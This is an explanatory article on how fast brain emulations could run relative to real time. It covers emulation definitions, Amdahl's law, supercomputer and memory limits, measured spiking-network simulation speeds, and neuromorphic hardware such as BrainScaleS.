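# Running brain emulations faster than real time, and what speed alone buys

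## What it means to run an emulated brain faster than real time

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Its speed depends on the computer running it, not on the chemistry that limits a living brain, so it could in principle think faster than the person it copies, fitting months or years of thought into one day. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and most statements about fast emulations are calculations or conjectures.

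The field took much of its vocabulary from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford. The report describes how much detail of a brain one might have to copy, and what scanning and computing each level of detail would need. It defines an emulation as successful if it produces the same behaviour and results as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

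### Emulation and simulation

In everyday use the two words overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them by what the program copies: a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results. Their strict version gives the brain a state x(t), which holds everything relevant about it at step t. One rule, f, turns that state and the inputs I into the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into outputs:

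x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. The t in these formulas counts steps, and the definition doesn't fix how many seconds a step takes, so an emulation can run at a different speed from the brain.

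No emulation of a real brain would meet the strict standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the copy and the original diverge. Brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the program's errors stay smaller than that noise. The emulation then behaves as the original might have, though perhaps not as the original would have on that occasion.

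*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction between emulating a brain and imitating its behavior, and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

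How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions, and participants in an informal poll at their workshop settled on levels four to six. Level four represents neurons as units that fire, level five adds the electrical properties of their membranes, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside and around them. Whole brain emulation is feasible only if, below some level, fine detail stops mattering to the behaviour above it, an assumption they call scale separation.

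The fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows how little a level-four model can contain. It starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and delay (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The strength of each connection is the number of synapses (contact points) in the map multiplied by one constant, which the researchers found by trial and error, with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition. The map leaves out the true strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Even so, when the researchers activated the neurons that sense sugar, activity spread through the model in patterns that matched recordings from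 real flies reasonably well, according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

### Measuring speed

The speedup, S, is the number of seconds of simulated brain time that the program completes per second of clock time, which is time measured outside the computer. At S = 1 the emulation runs in real time, and at S = 1,000 it runs a thousand times faster. Subjective time is time measured by the emulated brain's own processes, and it equals S times clock time. This definition does not settle whether a subjective year also feels like a year.

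| Speedup (S) | Clock time per subjective year | Subjective length of one clock day | Subjective wait for a one-second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 days | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 46 minutes | 2.7 years | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | about 2,740 years | 11.6 days |

The computer simulates this brain time in short time steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds each, so a second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. The machine has 0.1 milliseconds of clock time to compute each step at S = 1, but only 100 nanoseconds at S = 1,000. A finer level of detail makes this harder because faster processes need shorter steps. Some processes inside cells would call for steps of one microsecond, which means a million steps for every second of brain time.

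The steps must run serially, one after another, because x(t+1) depends on x(t). Within a step, much of the work is parallel. Each neuron's new state depends on the old states of the others, so many processors can divide up the neurons and work at the same time. Adding processors can therefore shorten each step, up to a point, but it can't make successive steps run at the same time.

### Jobs that speed up only in part

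Most jobs that a person might give to a fast emulation include some waiting on other people, machines or experiments. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect. If a fraction f of a job runs S times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

times faster. (This f is a fraction, and has nothing to do with the update rule above.)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for laboratory results, so that f = 0.9. At S = 10, the thinking takes 9 days and the project takes 19, a gain of about 5.3 times. At S = 1,000, the thinking takes a little over two hours and the project takes just over ten days, a gain of 9.9 times. At S = 1,000,000, the thinking takes about eight seconds, but the project still takes ten days. No speedup can raise the gain above 1/(1 − f), which is ten in this example.

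The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies Amdahl's law to a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside, a speedup of 365. Programmers who went in would come out a day later with a year's worth of new code, but their company would still have to test, review and deliver it to customers. Even with a connection to the outside, a web page that normally loads in a second would take more than six minutes by the room's clock.

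The emulation's subjective wait also gets longer as S rises. At S = 1,000, the ten laboratory days in the example last 27 subjective years. The emulation can avoid sitting through those years by switching to another task or slowing itself to real time, as the same essay points out, but neither choice brings the laboratory results sooner.

### Uniform speedup

Suppose a computer simulates a brain, its body and its surroundings, including other people, and runs all of them S times faster. Nothing inside the simulation could detect the change. The computer works out each state of the emulation from the previous state and the inputs. If the inputs come from simulated surroundings that advance in step with the brain, the sequence of states is the same at every speed. The emulated person therefore has the same thoughts and perceptions in a fast run as in a slow one, and cannot notice the difference.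 A simulated wristwatch would not reveal the speed, because it runs faster by the same factor. If the program adds random noise to imitate the brain's own, two runs may differ, but the differences carry no information about speed.

The San Francisco company Eon Systems built a virtual fly by combining the Shiu model with a simulated body. According to its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program calculates the brain's response to sensory input, simulates the body's next 15 milliseconds, and then feeds the new sensory input back to the brain. The fly would take the same path to its food whether the computer spent a microsecond or a week on each round.

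Speed alone therefore does not change what an emulation thinks. An emulation closed off in this way, thinking for one subjective year at S = 1,000,000, would reach the same conclusions as at S = 1, but in 32 seconds instead of a year. Speed can have further effects only where the speedup is not uniform, or where someone outside cares when the answer arrives.

A deadline is the simplest case. If a decision is due on Friday, a faster emulation gets more thinking done by then, so its answer may be better.

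Another source of uneven speedup is the outside world, which keeps its ordinary pace. To an emulation at S = 10, live speech is ten times slower, and a voice with a pitch of 120 hertz drops to 12, below the range of human hearing. A program would have to record the speech and play it back at the right speed, and the emulation would still wait a long time for each sentence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's view that the outside world would seem very slow to such a system, and that the system might cope in part by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. A virtual world restores uniform speedup as long as nothing inside it depends on information from outside.

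Speed can also have an effect if some of the brain's processes speed up more than others. An engineer might speed up signals between neurons more than the rest of the brain, including the chemistry that strengthens or weakens synapses. The update rule is then no longer f, and the sequence of states changes. The emulation might think better or worse than the original, or have seizures, and we can't predict which from the uniform speedup argument. The same problem arises with the body. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation needs the brain and only some parts of the body, but any parts it does need, such as hormones that the brain responds to, must speed up by the same factor as the brain.

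### Where emulation stands at the end of 2026

The boldest claims are about the fruit fly. In March, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced that Eon Systems had uploaded one with "91% behavior accuracy". In the company's video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. In Eon's own, more modest technical account, a small number of neurons that carry commands from brain to body switch on controllers, and engineers had already trained the walking controllers to imitate a real fly. For that reason, the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* attributes the lifelike walking to the body model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that a group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington then connected the connectome of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body, with a trained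 network in between, and got it to walk. If a worm's 300 or so neurons can make a fly's body walk, walking is weak evidence that a model of a fly's brain is right. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed in the same article that the company had not made a full copy of a fly. Comparisons with living brains are better evidence. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reported that in November researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that links the fly's nerve cord to each of its 96 leg muscles. When they prompted the model to turn left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of real flies making similar movements. This supports the model's account of steering, but it doesn't show that the model reproduces a whole fly.

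Most models also lack plasticity, the changes in a brain's connections by which it learns and remembers. Eon lists plasticity and learning among the things its fly largely lacks, and Schons, who counts plasticity as a necessary part of any emulation, finds that no existing model has all the necessary parts. A brain that cannot learn would finish a subjective year having learned nothing, so this gap is decisive for a fast emulation. Even a brain as small as that of the worm *C. elegans* is hard to emulate. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten maps of its wiring, and models with simulated bodies reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, and less than a third when the worm moves freely. Modellers therefore lack much of the data they need to set each neuron's properties. Detailed models exist for pieces of the mouse brain. No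 human emulation exists, although a 2024 simulation matched the human neuron count, with largely guessed wiring and at 1/120 of real time. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, reported an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts expert forecasts for a human brain in the mid-2040s at the earliest, assuming that artificial general intelligence does not come first, and notes that these forecasts generally mean running the brain for a few seconds.

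A human emulation that could learn and could run for years of subjective time would raise three questions about speed. The first is how large S could be, given that the steps must run in sequence and that each one uses energy and costs money. The second is whether the extra subjective time would produce better thoughts or the same thoughts sooner, and in which kinds of work. The third is whether the person would stay psychologically human while living through subjective years between messages from the outside world.

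## How fast one emulated brain could run on digital hardware

To run at S times real time, a machine that simulates a brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds must finish each step in 100/S microseconds. In that time it must compute the new state of every neuron, read and write data in memory, and carry spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons signal, between chips.

### The time budget

Suppose one chip working alone would need C microseconds per step for computing and M microseconds for memory traffic, and that P chips share both jobs evenly. Let L be the latency in microseconds, the delay before a message from one chip reaches another. The step fits its budget if

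(C + M)/P + L ≤ 100/S

so the highest possible speedup is

S = 100 / ((C + M)/P + L)

Doubling the number of chips halves the first term but doesn't reduce L. A message has to pass through network cards, cables and switches however few neurons each chip holds, and in a bigger machine it usually passes through more of them. As the number of chips grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and S approaches 100/L. This is Amdahl's law again, with latency as the part that doesn't speed up.

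In current supercomputers, L is about one microsecond at best. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with 22,680 nodes (individual computers). If the chips exchange messages at every step, that would limit the speed to about 93 times real time.

Longer steps would leave more time to compute each one, but they make the simulation coarser. SpiNNaker, a digital machine built for simulating neurons, was designed for steps of one millisecond. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpiNNaker at first ran 20 times slower than real time when researchers used it to simulate a patch of cortex in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

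### The memory wall

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips (the amount of data they can carry per second), rather than arithmetic.

A rough calculation posted online in 2026 estimates how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, would be needed to run a model of a human brain in real time. It uses a reference model from Zanichelli and colleagues with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Each neuron has five electrical compartments, with equations for the currents through their membranes, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens according to its recent activity.

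| Requirement | Total | One H100 supplies | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second | 67 trillion per second | 209,000 |
| Holding the synapses, at 16 bytes each | 2.7 petabytes | 80 gigabytes | 34,000 |
| Reading every synapse at every step | 27 exabytes per second | 3 terabytes per second | 9 million |

Reading the synapses is by far the most demanding part of the emulation. Nearly all of that reading is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. At one spike per second, a synapse receives a spike in only one time step out of 10,000.

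Event-driven simulation avoids the waste by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes the synapse's state decays along a known exponential curve, so the program can calculate the current value directly instead of simulating thousands of steps. The estimate is about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 operations per second for a synapse updated at every step. At one spike per second, this cuts the arithmetic for synapses by a factor of 800. The program still has to update every neuron at every step, so total arithmetic falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Memory traffic falls about 2,500-fold, to 11 petabytes per second.

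The remaining requirement is enough memory to hold all the synapses. Including long-term plasticity doubles the data per synapse, while storing numbers at lower precision saves some space. The total is then 3.5 petabytes, which would fill about 44,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses would reduce it to about 2 petabytes, or 25,000 chips, although nobody has validated such pruning in a detailed brain model. The final estimate is a round 20,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000.

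Estimates of the arithmetic required also vary widely. Joe Carlsmith's central figure from 2020 is 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that is for doing the brain's cognitive work by any method, not necessarily by copying its mechanisms. The reference model needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ in its event-driven form and 3 × 10¹⁹ if the program includes long-term plasticity and updates everything at every step. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) notes that the 2024 simulation that matched the human neuron count had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ operations per second). Wang and Aimone infer that today's largest computers are about big enough to model every synapse. The simulation ran far slower than real time, however, so their comparison applies to the model's size, not its speed. They also expect that learning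 rules and branching dendrites, the fibres on which neurons receive signals, may eventually make neurons take more computation than synapses, in which case event-driven simulation of synapses would save much less.

### The estimate of five times real time

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. A five-compartment neuron takes 345 operations per step, so each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. At the H100's half-precision speed of 130 trillion operations per second, that takes 11.4 microseconds. At five times real time (S = 5), each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves almost nine for synapses and messages. At S = 10, the time available is shorter than the neuron computation alone. At S = 100, it is one microsecond, about as long as a single trip across the network, so there is no room for any higher speed. The estimated ceiling is therefore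 about five times real time.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the chips always working at full speed and on half precision being good enough. At single precision the neurons alone would take 22 microseconds, and the speedup could not exceed 4.5.

Memory traffic is a bigger problem. If pruning has removed half of the synapses and the average neuron fires once a second, about 425,000 spikes arrive at synapses on each chip in every step. At the estimate's 64 bytes per arrival, that is 27 megabytes of traffic, which would take nine microseconds at the chip's full memory bandwidth. But the synapses are scattered across memory, and the estimate's figure for scattered access is only 10–30% of full bandwidth, so the traffic would take 30 to 91 microseconds. Adding the computing time and one microsecond of latency gives 43 to 103 microseconds per step, or a speedup between 1 and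 2.3. If neurons fired three times a second on average, the emulation would run slower than real time.

By the estimate's figures, 20,000 chips would run the model at about one or two times real-time speed. Transferring data to and from memory while the chips compute would make it somewhat faster.

### Adding more chips

The fleet stops at 20,000 chips because that is the number that can hold the synapses, and a larger one would cost more per emulation. That is an economic limit. A richer operator could spread the same brain over more chips, which would leave each of them with fewer neurons to compute and fewer synapses to read. The formula gives these speeds, if latency stays at one microsecond:

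| Chips | Clock time per step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 43–103 microseconds | 1–2.3 |
| 200,000 | 5–11 microseconds | 9–19 |
| 2,000,000 | 1.4–2 microseconds | 50–71 |
| Unlimited | 1 microsecond | 100 |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the emulation almost ten times faster, and later increases speed it up by smaller and smaller factors. The table is optimistic because it assumes that the work divides evenly and that two million chips can exchange messages as quickly as two neighbouring chips.

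Feng and colleagues observed both ends of this curve on LineShine. Their model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses ran about 3.8 times faster on 18,432 nodes than on 4,608, which is 94% of the ideal fourfold gain. With a model of half a brain, the same software kept 93% of the ideal gain up to 9,216 nodes but only 71% at 18,432, because each node had too little computing to do while messages were in transit.

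Schöfmann and colleagues found that adding chips can slow a simulation down. They simulated about 77,000 neurons on four IPUs, machine-learning chips from Graphcore that keep fast memory next to each processor core. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, or 4.4 microseconds per step. On eight chips it ran at most 15.6 times faster than real time, or 6.4 microseconds per step. Each chip had half as much work to do, but the longer communication paths added more time than this saved.

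Their result also shows how unevenly the work can be divided. They calculated that an average processor thread (one of several streams of work on a core) would handle 2.7 synapses per step, while the busiest would handle about 18. The cores have to wait for one another after each operation, so the busiest thread determines how long the step takes. This kind of imbalance is unavoidable in event-driven simulation, because nobody can know in advance which neurons will fire together.

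### How often chips must exchange spikes

The time budget above assumes that all the chips exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds. They can exchange them less often, because a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre and cross a synapse, and it can't affect the receiving neuron until it arrives. If the shortest delay between neurons on two different chips is one millisecond, each chip can compute ten steps before it needs spikes from the other.

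Simulators already make use of this. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) describes the usual program as nested loops. The outer loop exchanges spikes once per minimum delay, and an inner loop computes the steps in between. NEST, a widely used simulator, works this way. The gain depends on the model. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) compares a network in which every delay is 1.5 milliseconds with more realistic networks whose delays go down to 0.1 milliseconds. The realistic networks need 15 times as many exchanges.

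Short delays occur mostly between neighbouring neurons. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) cites measurements in macaque monkeys of about 3.5 metres per second for fibres between visual areas. At that speed a spike needs several milliseconds to cover a few centimetres. The NEST simulator normally assigns neurons to nodes in turn, so every node holds neurons from every area, and the shortest delay anywhere in the brain determines how often all the nodes must exchange spikes. Lober and colleagues instead gave each area its own node. Neurons within an area still exchanged spikes every 0.1 milliseconds inside their node, but the nodes exchanged spikes with one another only once per millisecond.

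They tested this on an artificial network of 128 areas with 130,000 simplified neurons each. It ran 22.7 times slower than real time under the old scheme and 15.7 times slower under the new one. Under the old scheme, each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time took about 2.3 milliseconds to run. The nodes spent 1.6 milliseconds of that on their own work and the rest on exchanging spikes and waiting. The new scheme cut the exchanging and waiting from about 0.7 milliseconds per step to less than 0.3.

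Most of the time saved came from shorter waits between nodes rather than lower latency. Lober and colleagues found that the nodes lost more time waiting for the slowest among them than sending data. If the time a node needs for one step has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a step in which all the nodes wait for one another takes about μ + ξσ, where ξ grows with the number of nodes because a larger group is more likely to include a very slow one. If the nodes wait only after every D steps, fast and slow steps partly cancel out and the wait per step shrinks to ξσ/√D. For D = 10, the formula predicts 68% less waiting. The measured reduction was 48%, because a node that had become slow often stayed slow for thousands of steps. Raising D above 10 brought almost no further gain.

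When each area has its own node, the nodes simulating quieter areas have to wait for those simulating busier ones. When Lober and colleagues tried this scheme on a model of macaque visual cortex, area V2 produced 68% more spikes than average, which held up the other nodes. The scheme sped up the simulation by 42% on a newer supercomputer but made little difference on an older one.

Feng and colleagues use the delays to decide when to send each spike. In their model, a message between processes has an average of 76 steps before it is due, and some have as many as 354. Their software sends urgent spikes first and uses spare network capacity to send later ones early while the computing continues. This improved the whole simulation's performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication routines.

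Delays raise the limit on speedup set by messages between distant areas, but not the limit set by messages within an area. If distant areas exchange spikes once per millisecond, long-range messages have 1,000/S microseconds to arrive, so a latency of one microsecond would allow a speedup of up to 1,000. Messages within an area still have only 100/S microseconds. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so if it consisted of 100 equal areas, each would have 160 million. One area would occupy about 37 chips on the 20,000-chip machine and about 3,700 on the two-million-chip machine, which is the one that might reach S = 50. All the chips in an area would have to exchange spikes at every step. The limit therefore stays near 100 for ordinary networks unless designers make the links within an area faster than one microsecond.

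The minimum delay of 0.1 milliseconds is partly a modelling choice. In the network that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated, the delays follow a bell curve that the modellers cut off at one time step. A higher cut-off would leave more time for messages but would also change how neighbouring neurons affect one another.

### Measured speeds

The best-documented speeds come from a model of the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, based on data from rats and cats. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and research groups have competed to run it faster since its publication in 2014. *Constructive community race* (2025) reports that simulation time and energy per synaptic event both fell by a factor of about 100. Schöfmann and colleagues collected the fastest results. The first four rows of the table below are runs of this model, and neuroAIx is a system built from reprogrammable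 chips (FPGAs).

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed (real time = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit, NEST (2022) | 77,000 | 300 million | 2 nodes with ordinary processors | 1.9 |
| Same, GeNN (2023) | 77,000 | 300 million | 1 graphics processor | 3.7 |
| Same, neuroAIx (2023) | 77,000 | 300 million | 35 FPGA boards | 20 |
| Same, Graphcore (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 IPUs | 22.7 |
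| Macaque visual cortex, NEST GPU (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics processors | 1/15 |
| Artificial network of 128 areas, NEST (2026) | 16.6 million | 100 billion | 128 nodes | 1/16 |
| Human-scale model of Lu and colleagues (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | about 1/120 |

The macaque result comes from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The artificial network is the one that Lober and colleagues used, in its faster version.

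Only the smallest model runs faster than real time, and it has about a millionth of the human brain's neurons. The larger models run more slowly despite having far more hardware. Part of the reason is that large networks have to be spread over many nodes, and speed falls even when nodes are added in proportion to the size of the network. In tests by Lober and colleagues using the old scheme, a network of 16 areas on 16 nodes ran 9.4 times slower than real time, and a network of 128 areas on 128 nodes ran 22.7 times slower than real time.

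The models are also simple. The neurons in the microcircuit are points with no shape, like those in the fruit fly model of Shiu and colleagues, and its synapses never change. The 22.7-fold speedup leaves out the time to copy the spikes to another computer. That is normal in such benchmarks, but an emulation that talked to anyone would need to send its outputs off the chip.

A detailed model needs far more hardware than a simplified one. In 2025 a Japanese and American team used biological data from the Allen Institute to simulate a mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* called it the most detailed digital simulation of a mouse cortex so far. Feng and colleagues give the machine's size as 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. Lober and colleagues put 130,000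 of their simplified neurons on one node.

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a model with about twice as many synapses as the human-scale model of 2024. They report that their software sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, but not how many seconds of brain activity the run covered, so its speed relative to real time is unknown. The model's synapses are fixed too, because the researchers judged the biological evidence too limited to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain.

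Simulations at this scale can also avoid the memory wall by not storing every synapse, but an emulation could not. According to Golosio and colleagues, the 2024 software does not store individual synapses. The LineShine software can optionally recreate each synapse from a random-number generator whenever it is needed to transmit a spike, which in a test cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. This works because the wiring of these models is random within statistical rules and never changes. A particular person's synapses are not random draws, and they change as the person learns, so an emulation would have to store them and keep updating them. Golosio and colleagues do store every synapse, and they project that their method could fit 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer. They make no claim about how fast that simulation would run.

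The microcircuit's record speed depends on keeping every synapse in the chip's own fast memory, about 0.9 gigabytes per IPU. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need about 2.3 million IPUs. Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation already ran almost a third slower when they went from four chips to eight.

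## What purpose-built hardware and physics would allow

Ordinary supercomputers are slowed largely by having to fetch synapse data from separate memory and send spikes over a general-purpose network. People who expect speedups of thousands or millions of times either assume a machine built only to run brains or compare the physics of nerves with the physics of circuits.

### The clock-rate comparison

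A fast neuron fires about 200 times a second, and a processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second (2 gigahertz). Many people take the ratio, ten million, as how many times faster than real time a computer could run a mind.

But almost no useful operation finishes in one tick. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives figures for the A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Reading from its nearest cache (a small store of fast memory) takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

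An emulation has the same problem. At S = 10 million, the computer would have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step in 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), which is a fiftieth of a tick at 2 gigahertz. A machine that needed one tick per step, including messages, would reach S = 200,000, and one that needed n ticks would be limited to 200,000/n. The 20,000-chip machine described earlier needs about 20,000 ticks per step for its neurons alone.

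A more cautious version of the argument, with 1,000 successive operations per spike, still gives a speedup of 10,000. But a neuron that fires 200 times a second goes through 50 time steps between spikes, which leaves only 20 successive operations for each step. The machine therefore has ten nanoseconds per step to update the neuron and deliver any spikes.

Defenders of the comparison are right that maximum speed depends on the operations that must wait for one another, not on the total amount of arithmetic. In the discussion below the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection its own multiplier, so that none has to wait for a turn. The engineer put the brain's "clock" at one or two kilohertz and the H100's at 1.755 gigahertz, and concluded that such hardware could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

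A more detailed estimate in the same discussion treats a 300-millisecond human reaction as a pass through 187 layers of neurons. A millionfold speedup then leaves 1.6 nanoseconds per layer. If each layer needs ten clock cycles, the chip has to run at 6.25 gigahertz. At the H100's clock rate, the same design would reach a speedup of about 280,000 times. The estimate counts one round of multiplication per layer and leaves out the changes in each neuron's membrane that an emulation must track between spikes.

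Another participant objected that 10¹⁵ multipliers, packed as densely as on an H100, would cover about two square kilometres. Light could cross such a chip only about 300,000 times a second, which would limit the speed of a single clock. The engineer replied that the machine would consist of thousands of chips with separate clocks and optical links. This keeps the clocks fast, but messages between distant chips still take time.

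### Signal speed and the size of the machine

In *Scales*, a chapter of a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson uses signal travel times to set a ceiling on emulation speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. Circuit-board signals are therefore about one million times as fast as those in the fastest fibres and 300 million times as fast as those in the slowest. If signal delay were the only limit, a brain-sized machine could outpace a brain by the same factor, and a smaller machine could run faster still.

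A larger machine has a lower ceiling. If the brain is 0.15 metres across and the machine is D metres across, and nerve signals travel at v metres per second, then

S ≤ (150,000,000 / v) × (0.15 / D)

The table gives the result for Hanson's two extremes and for 3.5 metres per second, the speed Lober and colleagues cite for fibres between visual areas in macaques.

| Machine | Width | Fibres at 120 m/s | Fibres at 3.5 m/s | Fibres at 0.5 m/s |
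|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized | 0.15 m | 1.25 million | 43 million | 300 million |
| One rack | 2 m | 94,000 | 3.2 million | 22.5 million |
| Large hall | 100 m | 1,900 | 64,000 | 450,000 |
| Campus | 1 km | 190 | 6,400 | 45,000 |

The fastest nerve fibres put the lowest limit on speedup because the machine has the least time to match them. A cluster of 20,000 chips would fill a large hall, which would lower Hanson's bound from millions to between 1,900 and 450,000.

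Even these figures assume that the machine keeps the brain's layout, with neighbouring neurons on neighbouring chips. If engineers scattered the neurons at random, a spike due in 0.1 milliseconds of brain time might have to cross the whole hall, which takes 0.67 microseconds and limits S to 150. Switches and network cards add more delay. One hop on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds, in which a signal in a wire could travel 160 metres.

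Hanson estimates computing speed separately. Real neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds. If a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 of those cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. The 10,000 figure is illustrative, and the switching time comes from record-setting circuits, not processors. At 2 gigahertz, the same program would take five microseconds, a speedup of 4,000 times. Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

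### Circuits that merge memory and computation

Moving data takes energy as well as time. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell calculates that reading 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic data from memory three centimetres away takes almost 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. A biological synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, so only the neurons' signals have to travel, and they carry roughly 10,000 times less data.

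Cannell had earlier proposed an artificial cortex that copies this arrangement. It would use about 10¹⁴ memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through them. Each one could store a synapse's strength and multiply signals by it. Cannell expected the machine to run at gigahertz rates, a million times faster than a brain, on perhaps a megawatt of power.

Merging memory with computation would remove the memory wall, but spikes would still have to travel between brain regions. Cannell estimated the traffic in the brain's long-distance fibres at around 100 gigabits per second, which a millionfold speedup would raise to 100 petabits per second. Cannell later estimated that the best links then available would limit the speedup to between 100 and 1,000. The cortex has roughly 20 billion neurons, and if each fires once a second and 5% of the connections are long-distance,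 about a billion spikes travel between regions every second. With efficient encoding, that is about one gigabyte per second, or one terabyte per second at S = 1,000, which a few hundred computers with fast network links could carry.

This estimate allows about one byte per spike, although a plain label for one of 20 billion neurons takes 35 bits. It also counts only data volume, not latency. Still, the earlier limit on speedup, from the latency of messages between distant areas, was also about 1,000.

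A memristor at a fixed crossing can change only the strength of its connection, whereas a synapse can also grow, disappear or connect to a new partner. A machine that learned as a brain does would need some way to reroute its connections.

### Analog chips that already run fast

The closest existing hardware is BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University. A BrainScaleS chip represents each neuron with a small circuit whose voltage follows the same kind of equation as the neuron's membrane voltage, so the chip doesn't calculate that voltage. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls this physical modelling. The circuits don't run in time steps or fetch synapses from a separate memory.

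The circuits are fast because they have small capacitors and large currents. A membrane's voltage decays with a time constant of C/g, where C is its capacitance and g its conductance (how easily current flows through it). The same formula applies to the circuits, so their time constants are very short. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), they run 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than biology and cannot slow down to real time. Johannes Schemmel, the principal architect of the current generation, reports speedups of 1,000 to 100,000 times in earlier systems.

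The first generation of BrainScaleS put 384 chips on a single wafer, a silicon disc 20 centimetres across. Vogginger and Mayr (2026), in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*, give its capacity as nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses, and its speed as 10,000 times that of biology. At that speed, a year of activity takes 53 minutes. The second generation, BrainScaleS-2, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology and has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses per chip. Its on-chip processors can apply complex learning rules.

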